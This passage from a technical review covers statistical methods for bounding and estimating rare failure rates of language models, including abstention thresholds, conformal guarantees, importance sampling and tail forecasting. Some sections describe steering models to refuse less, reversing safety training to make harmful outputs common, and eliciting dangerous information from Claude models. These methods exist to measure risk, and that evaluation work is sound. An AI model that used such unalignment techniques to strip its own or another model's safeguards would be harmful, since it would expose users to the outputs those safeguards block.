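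The repair starts from a threshold that a separate labelled sample has shown to be safe with a margin, and limits how far the final calibration can loosen it. Suppose the safe threshold answers 600 of 1,000 questions with 30 errors, and the target is 20%. Each wrong answer adds 0.8 to the running total and each correct answer subtracts 0.2, so the total is 30 × 0.8 − 570 × 0.2, or −90. The total would stay below zero with up to 112 more wrong answers, so the final calibration may loosen the threshold past at most 112 more calibration questions. Even if all the added answers were wrong, 142 of the 712 answers would be wrong, which is just under 20%, so it no longer matters how the total rises and falls in between.

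The table shows some of the results for a target of 20%. Each cell gives the answer rate and then the error among answered.

| Benchmark and model | LEC | Safe threshold only | Safe threshold, then loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 99.96%, 16.0% | 67.3%, 5.4% | 77.5%, 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8%, 10.4% | 80.6%, 4.1% | 92.8%, 7.8% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8%, 20.2% | 37.2%, 9.9% | 39.0%, 10.4% |
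| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7%, 19.9% | 0.4%, 12.2% | 0.4%, 12.2% |

The method leaves many questions unanswered to maintain its guarantee. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the larger model could have answered almost everything with an error rate below 20%, but the repaired method declined more than a fifth of the questions. Much of this loss comes from starting at the threshold that passed the safety check by the widest margin. When the researchers started from the loosest threshold that passed, the model answered 99.97% of the questions with an error rate of 16.0%. On TriviaQA, the safe thresholds passed by only a small margin, so the method could hardly loosen them.

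The method also needs more labels than LEC, because it uses one sample to show that the starting threshold is safe and another to set the final one. With 20 candidate thresholds, a 5% target and 95% confidence, the first sample needs at least 117 questions, even if the model answers all of them correctly.

An older method, Learn then Test, runs a statistical test on the candidate thresholds, and it answered more questions than the repaired method in 51 of the 60 combinations. Its guarantee is also easier to use because it holds with high probability for the threshold the developer ends up with, while the repaired method's guarantee holds on average over final calibration sets. On this evidence, Learn then Test looks like the better choice for a developer who will calibrate once.

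### Similar promises, and the assumption behind them

A limit on wrong answers as a share of all questions is a weaker guarantee than the same limit as a share of answered questions. A system that answers 10 of 100 questions and gets 5 wrong meets a 5% limit over all questions, although half of its answers are wrong. Terven and colleagues point out that some methods for declining to answer guarantee only the weaker limit.

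Conformal prediction, a family of methods, offers another guarantee, which is that a set of answers contains the right one for, for example, 90% of questions. A system can meet this guarantee by returning larger sets when its confidence is low. Suppose it returns all four options for 50 of 100 multiple-choice questions and a single option for the other 50, of which 10 are wrong. The sets contain the right answer 90% of the time, but 20% of the single answers are wrong. The 90% is called "coverage", a word that many papers also use for the answer rate.

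All these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the calibration questions. Formally, they usually assume that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new question is equally likely. A new subject, a new group of users or a burst of harder questions breaks this assumption, and no one could detect the change from the calibration data. The generator, the confidence score and the standard for a right answer must also stay the same.

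*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) drops the assumption about questions. An opponent may choose each question after seeing how the system handled the earlier ones, and the system adjusts its threshold as it runs, using only feedback on its answers, such as a thumbs up or down. The guarantee is weaker. The number of wrong answers beyond the target share can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of questions, so 100 times as many questions allow ten times the excess. The excess shrinks as a share of all questions as they accumulate, but users who arrive early or just after a sudden change may get far more wrong answers than the target allows.

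## Estimating failures too rare to observe

If a system has not failed once in n independent test runs, its failure rate may still be as high as about 3/n. A system with failure rate p gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the limit holds with 95% confidence. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that showed no sign of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. By the 3/n rule, its rate could still be 0.11%, or about 1,100 failures in a million uses.

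The usual formula for a standard error gives zero when there are no failures, which makes the result look certain. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts that Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned medical researchers in 1983 not to infer zero risk from zero events. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the exact limits to a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson. The n in the rule counts independent runs, so repeated runs on the same prompt add less information than runs on new ones.

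Rare failures matter when a system has many users. A failure with a probability of one in 100,000 per use has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99999^100,000) of occurring at least once in 100,000 independent uses. Measuring such a rate by plain sampling takes many runs. The standard error is about √(p/n), where p is the failure rate and n is the number of runs, so a standard error of one-tenth of p takes 100/p runs. For a rate of one in 100,000, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that this is ten million runs, which would contain about 100 failures.

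| True failure rate | Chance of a failure in 100,000 uses | Failure-free runs needed to rule out a higher rate | Runs needed to measure it to within a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | >99.9% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 30 million | 1 billion |

A system also has to be much safer than the limit to reliably pass a test that allows no failures. A system with a true failure rate of one in a million still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 runs. Finding a few failures, as in the study of the story filter, gives only a rough estimate of the rate. With three failures, the 95% confidence interval extends from a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times that rate.

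### Sampling failure-prone inputs more often

Suppose 1% of prompts are risky and cause a failure in one run in 1,000, and the other 99% never cause one. The overall failure rate is one in 100,000, so an evaluator who runs 100,000 prompts in their usual mix expects a single failure. If the evaluator makes half of those prompts risky, they expect 50. They then correct for the changed mix by giving each risky prompt a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the 50 failures count as one. Sampling from the usual mix would take five million runs to estimate the rate as precisely.

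This method is called importance sampling. If P(z) is the probability of input z in use and Q(z) is its probability in the test, then

estimated failure rate = average of f(z) × P(z)/Q(z)

where f(z) is 1 if the system fails on z and 0 if it does not. The estimate is unbiased as long as the test can draw every input that might cause a failure.

The method saves runs only if the evaluator is right about where failures happen. In the example, an ordinary prompt has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, so one failure on an ordinary prompt would add as much to the estimate as 99 failures on risky ones. The estimate would rise by the same amount if the grader mistakenly marked one output from an ordinary prompt as a failure.

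Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find which inputs to test. They turned school word problems from GSM8K into nine templates with changeable names and numbers, each with about 100,000 versions. A program first draws versions at random, runs the model on them and collects the failures. It then makes the names and numbers in those failures more likely to be drawn, and repeats this for ten rounds, moving their probabilities a tenth of the way towards their frequencies among the failures each time. Finally, it mixes in some uniform sampling and applies the weighting formula. If a tenth of the final sample is uniform, no weight can exceed ten.

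The researchers tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each output they tested was selected by majority vote over several runs. Failures clustered on particular numbers. In a problem about a juggler's coloured balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The table shows how many times more inputs uniform sampling needed than the method did for a confidence interval of the same width.

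| Model and template | Fewest votes tested | Most votes tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 6 | 1.1× (4 votes) | 156× (16 votes) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, template 0 | 3.7× (4 votes) | 16.4× (16 votes) |
| gpt-oss-20b, template 8 | 4.4× (8 votes) | 4.6× (24 votes) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 4 | 1.1× (4 votes) | 1.0× (16 votes) |

Voting removes occasional slips but leaves the errors that a model makes nearly every time on certain numbers, and these errors are easier to find. The 156-fold saving is exceptional, since no other template gave more than about 17-fold. The method helps little when failures are spread evenly over the inputs.

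"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000, but the failure rates the researchers could measure were higher than that. On template 0 with 16 votes, they ranged from 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b to 0.061% for the Qwen model. When a model had no failures in a million inputs, the paper gives only an upper limit of 5.3 failures per million, from a two-sided 99% interval. The program has to find its first failures by chance before it can target its search, so searching for very rare failures takes a lot of computation.

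### Sampling from a model that fails more often

The same weighting works for different outputs to a single prompt. The evaluator samples from an altered model that fails more often, then weights each failed output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models give harmful answers by using altered versions that are less likely to refuse. The alteration adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity. On 313 harmful requests, the estimates agreed with those from plain sampling but took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The paper also shows that testing one answer per prompt can miss many failures. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000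 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Some of these may be grading errors, because a single answer wrongly graded as harmful is enough to add a request to the count.

The altered model has to produce every kind of failure that the original produces. If it almost never produces one kind, most tests will miss it and underestimate the failure rate, while the occasional test that includes it will greatly overestimate the rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Angell and colleagues reduce it by mixing the altered model's token probabilities with the original's.

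Reichherzer and colleagues obtain the altered model by reversing safety training. At each output token, they compare the probabilities before and after the training and push them in the opposite direction, past their values before training, until failures are common. In one test, Qwen3-8B completes a line of code that compares two secret tokens. Writing an ordinary equality test counts as a failure because its running time can leak information. Two thousand runs usually contained no failures either before or after training, so plain sampling took a few hundred thousand runs to show whether the training had helped. In the altered model, 124 of 1,024 outputs were failures.

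The researchers then estimate the original rates in two ways. One is importance sampling, and the other uses the token probabilities of the failures to calculate how fast the log failure rate changes with the strength of the alteration, then extrapolates linearly to the original models. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of direct measurement. With about 1,000 labelled outputs, the method could estimate rates as low as about one in 100,000. It requires access to both versions of the model and all their token probabilities, which outside evaluators of a commercial model rarely have.

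### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A prompt that caused no failure in testing may still have a small chance of causing one, and this chance differs between prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the highest of these chances to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to cause a failure.

For each test prompt, the evaluator estimates the probability p that one output is a failure and converts it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. The evaluator then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line:

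log(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b

The riskiest of n prompts should score about as high as the level that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Converting this score back gives the probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest and lowest values in a sample. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies log p by the same factor.

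In the next table, an evaluator has measured the first two probabilities and forecasts the rest. The base-ten logarithm of the probability moves a third of the way to zero at each step, from −6 to −4 and then to about −2.7.

| Number of prompts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the riskiest prompt | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.5% |

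Jones and colleagues tested the straight-line method on four Claude models with automatically generated prompts that asked for dangerous information on 19 topics. From sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so a minority of very bad ones must account for much of the average error. Underestimating the risk gives developers false confidence, and the straight-line method did so in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

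The forecasts also give the probability of at least one failure in n uses, 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the failure probability of prompt i. This probability can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. When the researchers forecast it from 1,000 prompts, the average logarithmic error was 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

In most of these tests, a failure meant producing one specific harmful sentence, because a program can compute its probability without sampling. Paraphrases did not count. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. The average logarithmic error for the riskiest prompt was only 0.17, but this required at least 100 answers for each of 10,000 prompts.

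Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the forecast can go wrong if the highest scores don't follow a straight line or if the test set lacks a rare and especially risky kind of prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 is of this kind, a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while 100,000 prompts in use would contain about ten. The forecast would then be too low even though both sets came from the same source. On toxic prompts from real users, the forecast underestimated the highest probability of a reply that began with an offensive word for all eleven models tested. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that the scores of its riskiest prompts follow the line. In a password game and a simulated maze, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of about 60 and 14.

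### Spending samples on promising beginnings

Some beginnings of a text are much more likely than others to lead to a failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from molecular simulation to generate more continuations of these beginnings without changing the model.

The program starts N texts, each with a weight of 1/N, and extends them all by a few tokens. It sorts them into groups by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then replaces each group with copies of its texts, chosen at random in proportion to their weights, so that all the groups are about the same size. It divides each group's total weight equally among the copies. The program keeps extending, sorting and copying the texts until they are complete. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the texts that end in failure.

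Suppose 98 of 100 texts look harmless at the first stop and two look risky. The program replaces the 100 texts with 50 copies drawn from each group. Each harmless copy has a weight of 0.98/50, or 0.0196, and each risky copy has a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004. If five of the risky copies end in failure and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. If that were the true rate, plain sampling of 100 texts would usually find no failures. However, the 50 risky copies come from only two beginnings, so they provide less information than 50 independent texts would.

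Each group keeps its total weight, so the estimate is unbiased however the program sorts the texts, though poor sorting makes it noisier. Liu and colleagues tested this on a story prompt for which a very small model wrote a toxic continuation about 1.24 times in 100,000. With 14,336 samples, the best sorting rule was as precise as plain sampling with 2.2 times as many. It sorted by the model's internal activity early in the text and by a toxicity score later. Two other rules did worse than plain sampling. Sorting by the toxicity score alone was only as precise as plain sampling with 0.38 times as many samples, and sorting at random was only as precise as plain sampling with 0.18 times as many.

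The best version returned an estimate of zero in about 3% of repetitions, whereas plain sampling would do so in 84%. Its estimates still had a standard deviation of 2.0 per 100,000, which is larger than the rate itself. The comparison rate is also uncertain, with a standard error of 28%, because it comes from only 13 failures in about a million plain samples.

The study tested Angell and colleagues' method and found it noisier than plain sampling on this prompt, so its 10- to 20-fold savings do not carry over to every task. On three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples each, the staged method's average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, and those of Angell and colleagues' method were off by 31% to 129%.

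Samples from staged sampling remain usable if the definition of failure widens. On another story prompt, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. The old samples from the best staged versions gave an estimate of 28.5, while those from Angell and colleagues' method gave 12.1, because that method's altered model had concentrated sampling on the original kind of failure.

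### Scoring the estimates

Wu and Hilton (2024) began research on low-probability estimation in language models with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often models with one, two or four layers would assign the highest probability to a particular token when given random inputs. They used 4.3 billion samples to measure the true rates, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

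Two forms of importance sampling did best. The next best method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's final internal state for each input into two parts and combines parts from different inputs, so 65,536 inputs would give about four billion combinations. It assumes the two parts are independent, which may be wrong, but it can give an estimate without finding a single failure. The setting was artificial because the tokens in each input were independent and a failure was defined as the model producing one particular token, which a developer could easily block.

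Comparing the methods requires a suitable error measure. Ordinary squared error is useless here because an estimate of zero is always very close to a tiny true rate. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true rate p to the estimate q:

loss = p/q − log(p/q) − 1

The error measure penalises underestimates more than overestimates, but it is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often produces when it finds no failures. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. Nobody could do this in practice, because the methods are meant to estimate those rates when they are unknown.

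Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite at zero:

loss = p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p) × (t + δ)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to q

The small constant δ keeps the loss finite, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The factor in front makes errors of the same ratio count about equally, whether the true rate is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. For any α, an honest estimate has the lowest expected loss. The values in the table omit δ, which hardly changes them.

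| Error in the estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 (Itakura–Saito) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |

The choice of α can determine which method wins. Parulekar and Liu introduced a staged method that searches the model's internal states instead of its inputs. With α = 1.5, it beat quadratic logit decomposition on two of the three models and tied on the other. With α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition won because it tends to overestimate. Evaluators should therefore decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate before they compare methods. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

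### Prompts from another source

Every method here, including the 3/n rule, estimates the failure rate for the source of prompts that the evaluator sampled. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and prompts in use come from the same source, and acknowledge that users may find new uses for a model and that attackers adapt to it. Importance sampling over inputs can correct for a change in the mix of known prompt types, but not for a type that the test left out. If risky prompts in the earlier example rose from 1% to 10% of use, reweighting the existing results would give the new failure rate, one in 10,000, without more runs.

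An estimate for a single prompt may not apply to a reworded version of it. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Adding a selector

Most of these studies measure the generator alone. Importance sampling over inputs is the easiest method to extend to the full system, because the evaluator can run the generator and selector together on each input, as Kim and colleagues did with a majority vote.

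With a filter, the failure rate on one prompt is b/a, where a is the probability that the filter accepts a draw and b is the probability that a draw is bad but accepted. The evaluator can estimate a from ordinary draws without labeling them. Only b is hard to measure, and the evaluator can estimate it with the methods that work on one prompt, importance sampling or staged sampling, by counting a text as a failure only if it is bad and the filter accepts it.

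For best-of-N, the weight of each bad candidate needs an extra factor of

N × u^(N−1)

where u is again the score percentile among the generator's ordinary candidates. With 16 candidates, a bad output at the 99th percentile of the scores counts 13.8 times, while one at the median counts 0.0005 times. An altered model that mostly produces blatant failures may therefore be of little help, because a good selector gives them low scores.

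To extrapolate from the riskiest prompts, the evaluator would use the probability that the delivered output fails on each prompt, rather than the probability that a single sample from the generator fails. If the selector works well, these probabilities are smaller, so estimating each one takes more samples or a method such as importance sampling. A selector may also reduce the risk of some prompts much more than others, so a straight line that fitted the generator's scores may not fit the whole system's. The evaluator can check this by fitting the line to a small part of the test set and testing whether it predicts the scores of the riskiest prompts in the rest.

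## Whether results hold on harder and unfamiliar questions

Suppose a filter accepts 90% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones. When half of the generator's outputs are good, about 5% of the accepted outputs are failures. When the questions get harder and only 10% of the outputs are good, 33% of the accepted outputs are failures, even though the filter's error rates haven't changed. If the filter also accepts 10% of bad outputs on the harder questions, the figure rises to 50%.

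### What can change between the test and use

| Generator's accuracy | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | All outputs accepted | Failures among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 13.5% | 33% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 18.0% | 50% |
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 10.5% | 43% |

The fall in accuracy causes most of the increase in failures here. To keep failures at 5% of the accepted outputs, the filter would have to accept only 0.56% of the bad ones. Compared with the second row, the filter makes more false accepts in the third row and more false rejects in the fourth.

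A selector's scores can also shift on unfamiliar subjects. Suppose a filter accepts any output that scores above 0.8, and outputs on an unfamiliar subject score 0.1 higher than equally good outputs on a familiar one. More bad outputs will pass, even though the filter still separates good outputs from bad ones as well as before. Raising the threshold to 0.9 for that subject would restore the old error rates. This shift doesn't affect best-of-N, which compares only candidates for the same question, because their scores all rise by the same 0.1.

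### GopherCite, a case from 2022

When the standard of success changes along with the questions, a drop in the score is hard to interpret. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a question-answering system that DeepMind built from its 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher. The system sends the user's question to Google Search, gives the resulting pages to the model, and returns an answer supported by a word-for-word quote.

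GopherCite uses best-of-N sampling with up to 64 candidates, taking the retrieved pages in turn. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 33,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, scores each candidate. Its input is the question, the answer and the quote, without the rest of the page, so it has the same information as the user.

Raters counted an answer as a success only if it was both "plausible" and "supported". An answer was plausible if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation. It was supported if the quote was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true.

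The test questions came from two collections. Natural Questions contains short factual questions, and the researchers removed any whose wording, answer or Wikipedia page also appeared in the training set. That left 307, of which 115 had ratings for every system. ELI5 ("Explain like I'm five") contains requests for explanations from a Reddit forum. The researchers kept only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link and was neither very long nor very short, which probably made the set easier. Of these, 121 had ratings for every system.

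The tests used two versions of the generator, one trained only on answers that raters had approved and the other trained further with reinforcement learning against the reward model.

| Questions | Generator | First answer succeeds | Selected answer succeeds | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Approved answers only | 50.4% | 80.0% | 64 |
| Natural Questions | With reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 74.8% | 64 |
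| ELI5 | Approved answers only | 36.4% | 57.9% | 64 |
| ELI5 | With reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 66.9% | 16 |

Reranking cut the failure rate on Natural Questions from about 50% to 20%, close to the 16.5% for the collection's own human-written answers. Reinforcement learning improved the first answer on both collections, but it did not improve the selected answer on Natural Questions. The researchers suggest that this training made the candidates less varied, which left the selector less to choose from. The 90% confidence intervals extend 6 to 8 points on each side, so the gains from reranking are clear but the difference between 80.0% and 74.8% is not. The researchers also chose 64 and 16 candidates because those numbers gave the best results on the same questions, so the best figures may be slightly high.

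The reward model's score also worked as a measure of confidence. When the system declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions with the lowest scores, its success rate on the rest rose above 90% on Natural Questions and above 80% on ELI5. Using thresholds on the generator's own probabilities to decide which questions to decline worked less well.

The reward model's training data included questions from both collections. Menick and colleagues then tried TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tend to draw out popular falsehoods. Raters judged the same answers twice, first for support and plausibility, then for truth and informativeness. In the second round, they saw each answer without its quote, next to the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers.

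| System | Supported and plausible | True and informative | True | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher with a standard prompt | not rated | 21.2% | 31.0% | 82.2% |
| GopherCite, best of 16 | 59.3% | 22.2% | 22.4% | 96.9% |

GopherCite was no better than plain Gopher at giving answers that were both true and informative. It gave fewer true answers and more informative ones, partly because it was trained to always answer directly. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it said they burn them and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

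Most of the drop from 80.0% on Natural Questions to 22.2% on TruthfulQA comes from the change of criterion rather than from unfamiliar questions. By the original criterion, the score fell by about 21 points, to 59.3%, which is close to the 57.9% that this generator achieved on ELI5. Some of that fall may be due to using 16 candidates instead of 64. The other 37 points are the difference between the two criteria's ratings of the same TruthfulQA answers.

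The two causes can't be fully separated, though. For most factual questions, a supported answer is usually also true, so the gap between the criteria would probably have been much smaller on Natural Questions. The gap is wider on TruthfulQA because satire, slogans and fiction contain quotes that support false answers, while few pages state that Red Bull does not make wings grow. The raters' instructions mentioned truth, but the training data contained no cases like these, and the raters' comments suggest that they knew some of the "supported" answers were false. The study gives no truthfulness score for GopherCite's first answer, so it doesn't show whether reranking made the answers more or less true.

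### Confidence on a mixture of subjects

A confidence threshold can fail when familiar and unfamiliar questions are mixed. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a small BERT model to find answers in Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set. They tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and one of five other sets, such as news or trivia questions. The model correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions but 18% to 48% of those from the other sets.

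The model gave its answers lower probabilities on unfamiliar questions, but not low enough to match its drop in accuracy. At a probability of 0.6, about 80% of its answers to SQuAD questions were right, compared with 45% for unfamiliar questions. A single threshold therefore accepted too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. When all the questions came from one source, familiar or not, ranking answers by probability separated right from wrong about as well as the alternative the researchers proposed.

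That alternative was a separate classifier that predicted whether an answer was right from the model's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. The researchers trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from another set, always different from the unfamiliar set used in the test. The table gives averages over all 20 pairings of sets.

| Confidence score | Answer rate at 20% error | Answer rate at 10% error |
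|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD and another set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect score | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Examples from an unfamiliar subject other than the one tested were better than none, though most of the gain came from having a classifier at all. The benefit was larger when the two unfamiliar sets resembled each other, and no set helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The figures are based on the best threshold for the mixed test set, which a developer would not know in advance. A threshold tuned on SQuAD alone could miss the target error rate by a wide margin.

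Unfamiliar questions can change the grader's error rate too. In one pairing, Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 confident answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong and found that 62 were valid alternatives or differed only slightly from the expected span of text.

A system can check whether an input resembles its training data instead of judging whether the answer is right. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested this with a model trained to summarise BBC articles. On articles from CNN, the model sometimes produced the summary "All images are copyrighted". Perplexity, which is low when the model gives its own output a high probability, would need to be higher on unfamiliar articles to flag them, but it was on average lower for articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* than for the BBC's.

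A score based on distances in the model's internal activity detected unfamiliar texts much better than perplexity did. The researchers averaged the activity over each text, fitted one Gaussian distribution to texts from the training set and another to general web text, and compared a new text's distances from the two. Given one BBC summary and one CNN or *Daily Mail* summary, the score identified the unfamiliar one 96% of the time, compared with 42% for perplexity.

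An unfamiliar input does not always lead to a bad output. Human ratings of the summaries agreed weakly with perplexity on BBC articles (a rank correlation of 0.26) and hardly at all on casual dialogues (0.07). The distance score was almost useless among BBC articles (0.05) but useful on a mixture of sources (0.39). Adding the two scores together raised the correlation on the mixture to 0.42. Ren and colleagues also found that a translation model performed best on legal texts from another collection, so a system that declined everything from a new source would have rejected good translations.

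### Harder problems

The older studies used models that are now obsolete, but newer experiments show how difficulty affects a selector that reasons before giving a verdict. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models, including GPT-4o and small members of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, judge each other's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning without seeing the reference answers. They measured each problem's difficulty by the models' average success rate on it.

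On harder problems, the judges accepted fewer of the correct answers, while the share of wrong answers they accepted showed no consistent trend. For the filter at the start of this section, harder problems therefore move the system towards the fourth row of the table, with lower accuracy and more false rejects. One possible reason, which the researchers examined, is that a judge often works through the problem itself, makes a mistake, and rejects a correct answer that disagrees with its own.

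A more capable judge helped mainly on problems of medium difficulty, where judging improved steadily with the judge's ability to solve them. On the easiest and hardest problems, GPT-4o improved the delivered answers little more than Qwen2.5-7B did, and neither helped much.

Difficulty also makes best-of-N less predictable. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that best-of-N does worse on hard questions because the pool contains fewer correct candidates and their scores overlap more with those of the wrong ones. They estimated how often best-of-64 would succeed on each of 500 mathematics problems if repeated with new candidates. The probability was between 10% and 90% for about 175 problems, so a single run on any of these gives little information about how often the method would solve it.

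Proofs are a hard test because they have no final answer to check. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads and similar contests, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. A step failed if it was wrong, depended on an earlier mistake, or used a result without properly justifying it.

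One selector, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, an older test, but only 37.3 on the new one. Weaker selectors failed by marking nearly every step as correct. GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the fully correct solutions but also about 80% of the flawed ones. These rates are calculated from two averages of them that Pandit and colleagues report. If 10% of a generator's proofs were correct, filtering with GPT-4.1 would only lower the share of flawed proofs from 90% overall to 88% among those it accepted.

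GPT-5, the best of the 29 selectors, did far better. It accurately judged 94% of one kind of solution (correct or incorrect) and 86% of the other, but the averages don't show which figure is which. With the same generator, between 40% and 58% of the proofs it accepted would be wrong. A generator this weak is realistic, since only 4 of the 72 solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 were entirely correct. Newer models may be better at both writing and checking proofs.

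Difficulty alone does not explain the drop from 78.3 to 37.3, because the questions and the criterion changed together, as they did with GopherCite. Most ProcessBench problems have a short final answer, and weaker generators wrote the solutions. Selectors of this type learn to predict whether a step could lead to the right final answer, which is a looser standard than the mathematicians applied.

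The older test, ProcessBench, had become too easy. *OPV* (2025) reports that most models that reason at length score above 90 on it when they only have to say whether a solution contains an error. Most of the open-weight ones had trouble locating the errors in a more varied set of problems. Detecting an error matters more than locating it for a developer who uses the selector only to accept or reject whole solutions.

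Some selectors keep their advantage on harder problems. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to check solutions forwards from the premises and backwards from the conclusion, running Python code when a calculation needs checking. All the selectors chose from the same 128 candidates for each problem.

| Benchmark | Untrained Qwen3-4B | Trained selector with tools | Difference (points) |
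|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 92.2% | 93.3% | 1.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 72.4% | 79.0% | 6.6 |
| Gaokao2023 (Chinese university entrance) | 51.9% | 57.4% | 5.5 |
| AIME24 (harder competition problems) | 36.7% | 53.3% | 16.6 |

The delivered failure rate still rises from 7% to 47% down the table. Without the success rate of a single draw or a perfect selector, we can't tell how much of this comes from the generator. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the largest difference amounts to five of them. The selector also takes more compute, since it produces over three times as many tokens per check as the untrained model.

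### Candidates from another generator

Developers often replace the generator and keep the selector, so the selector must score outputs unlike those it was trained on. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a small reward model chose the better of two summaries when the English texts, the summaries or both were translated into French, Spanish or German. Accuracy was 72.3% in English, 70.3% with translated texts and 65.7% with translated summaries. Unfamiliar candidates thus lowered accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did, and they also made the reward model more overconfident. The study tested only one reward model, and translation changes the outputs more than most new generators would.

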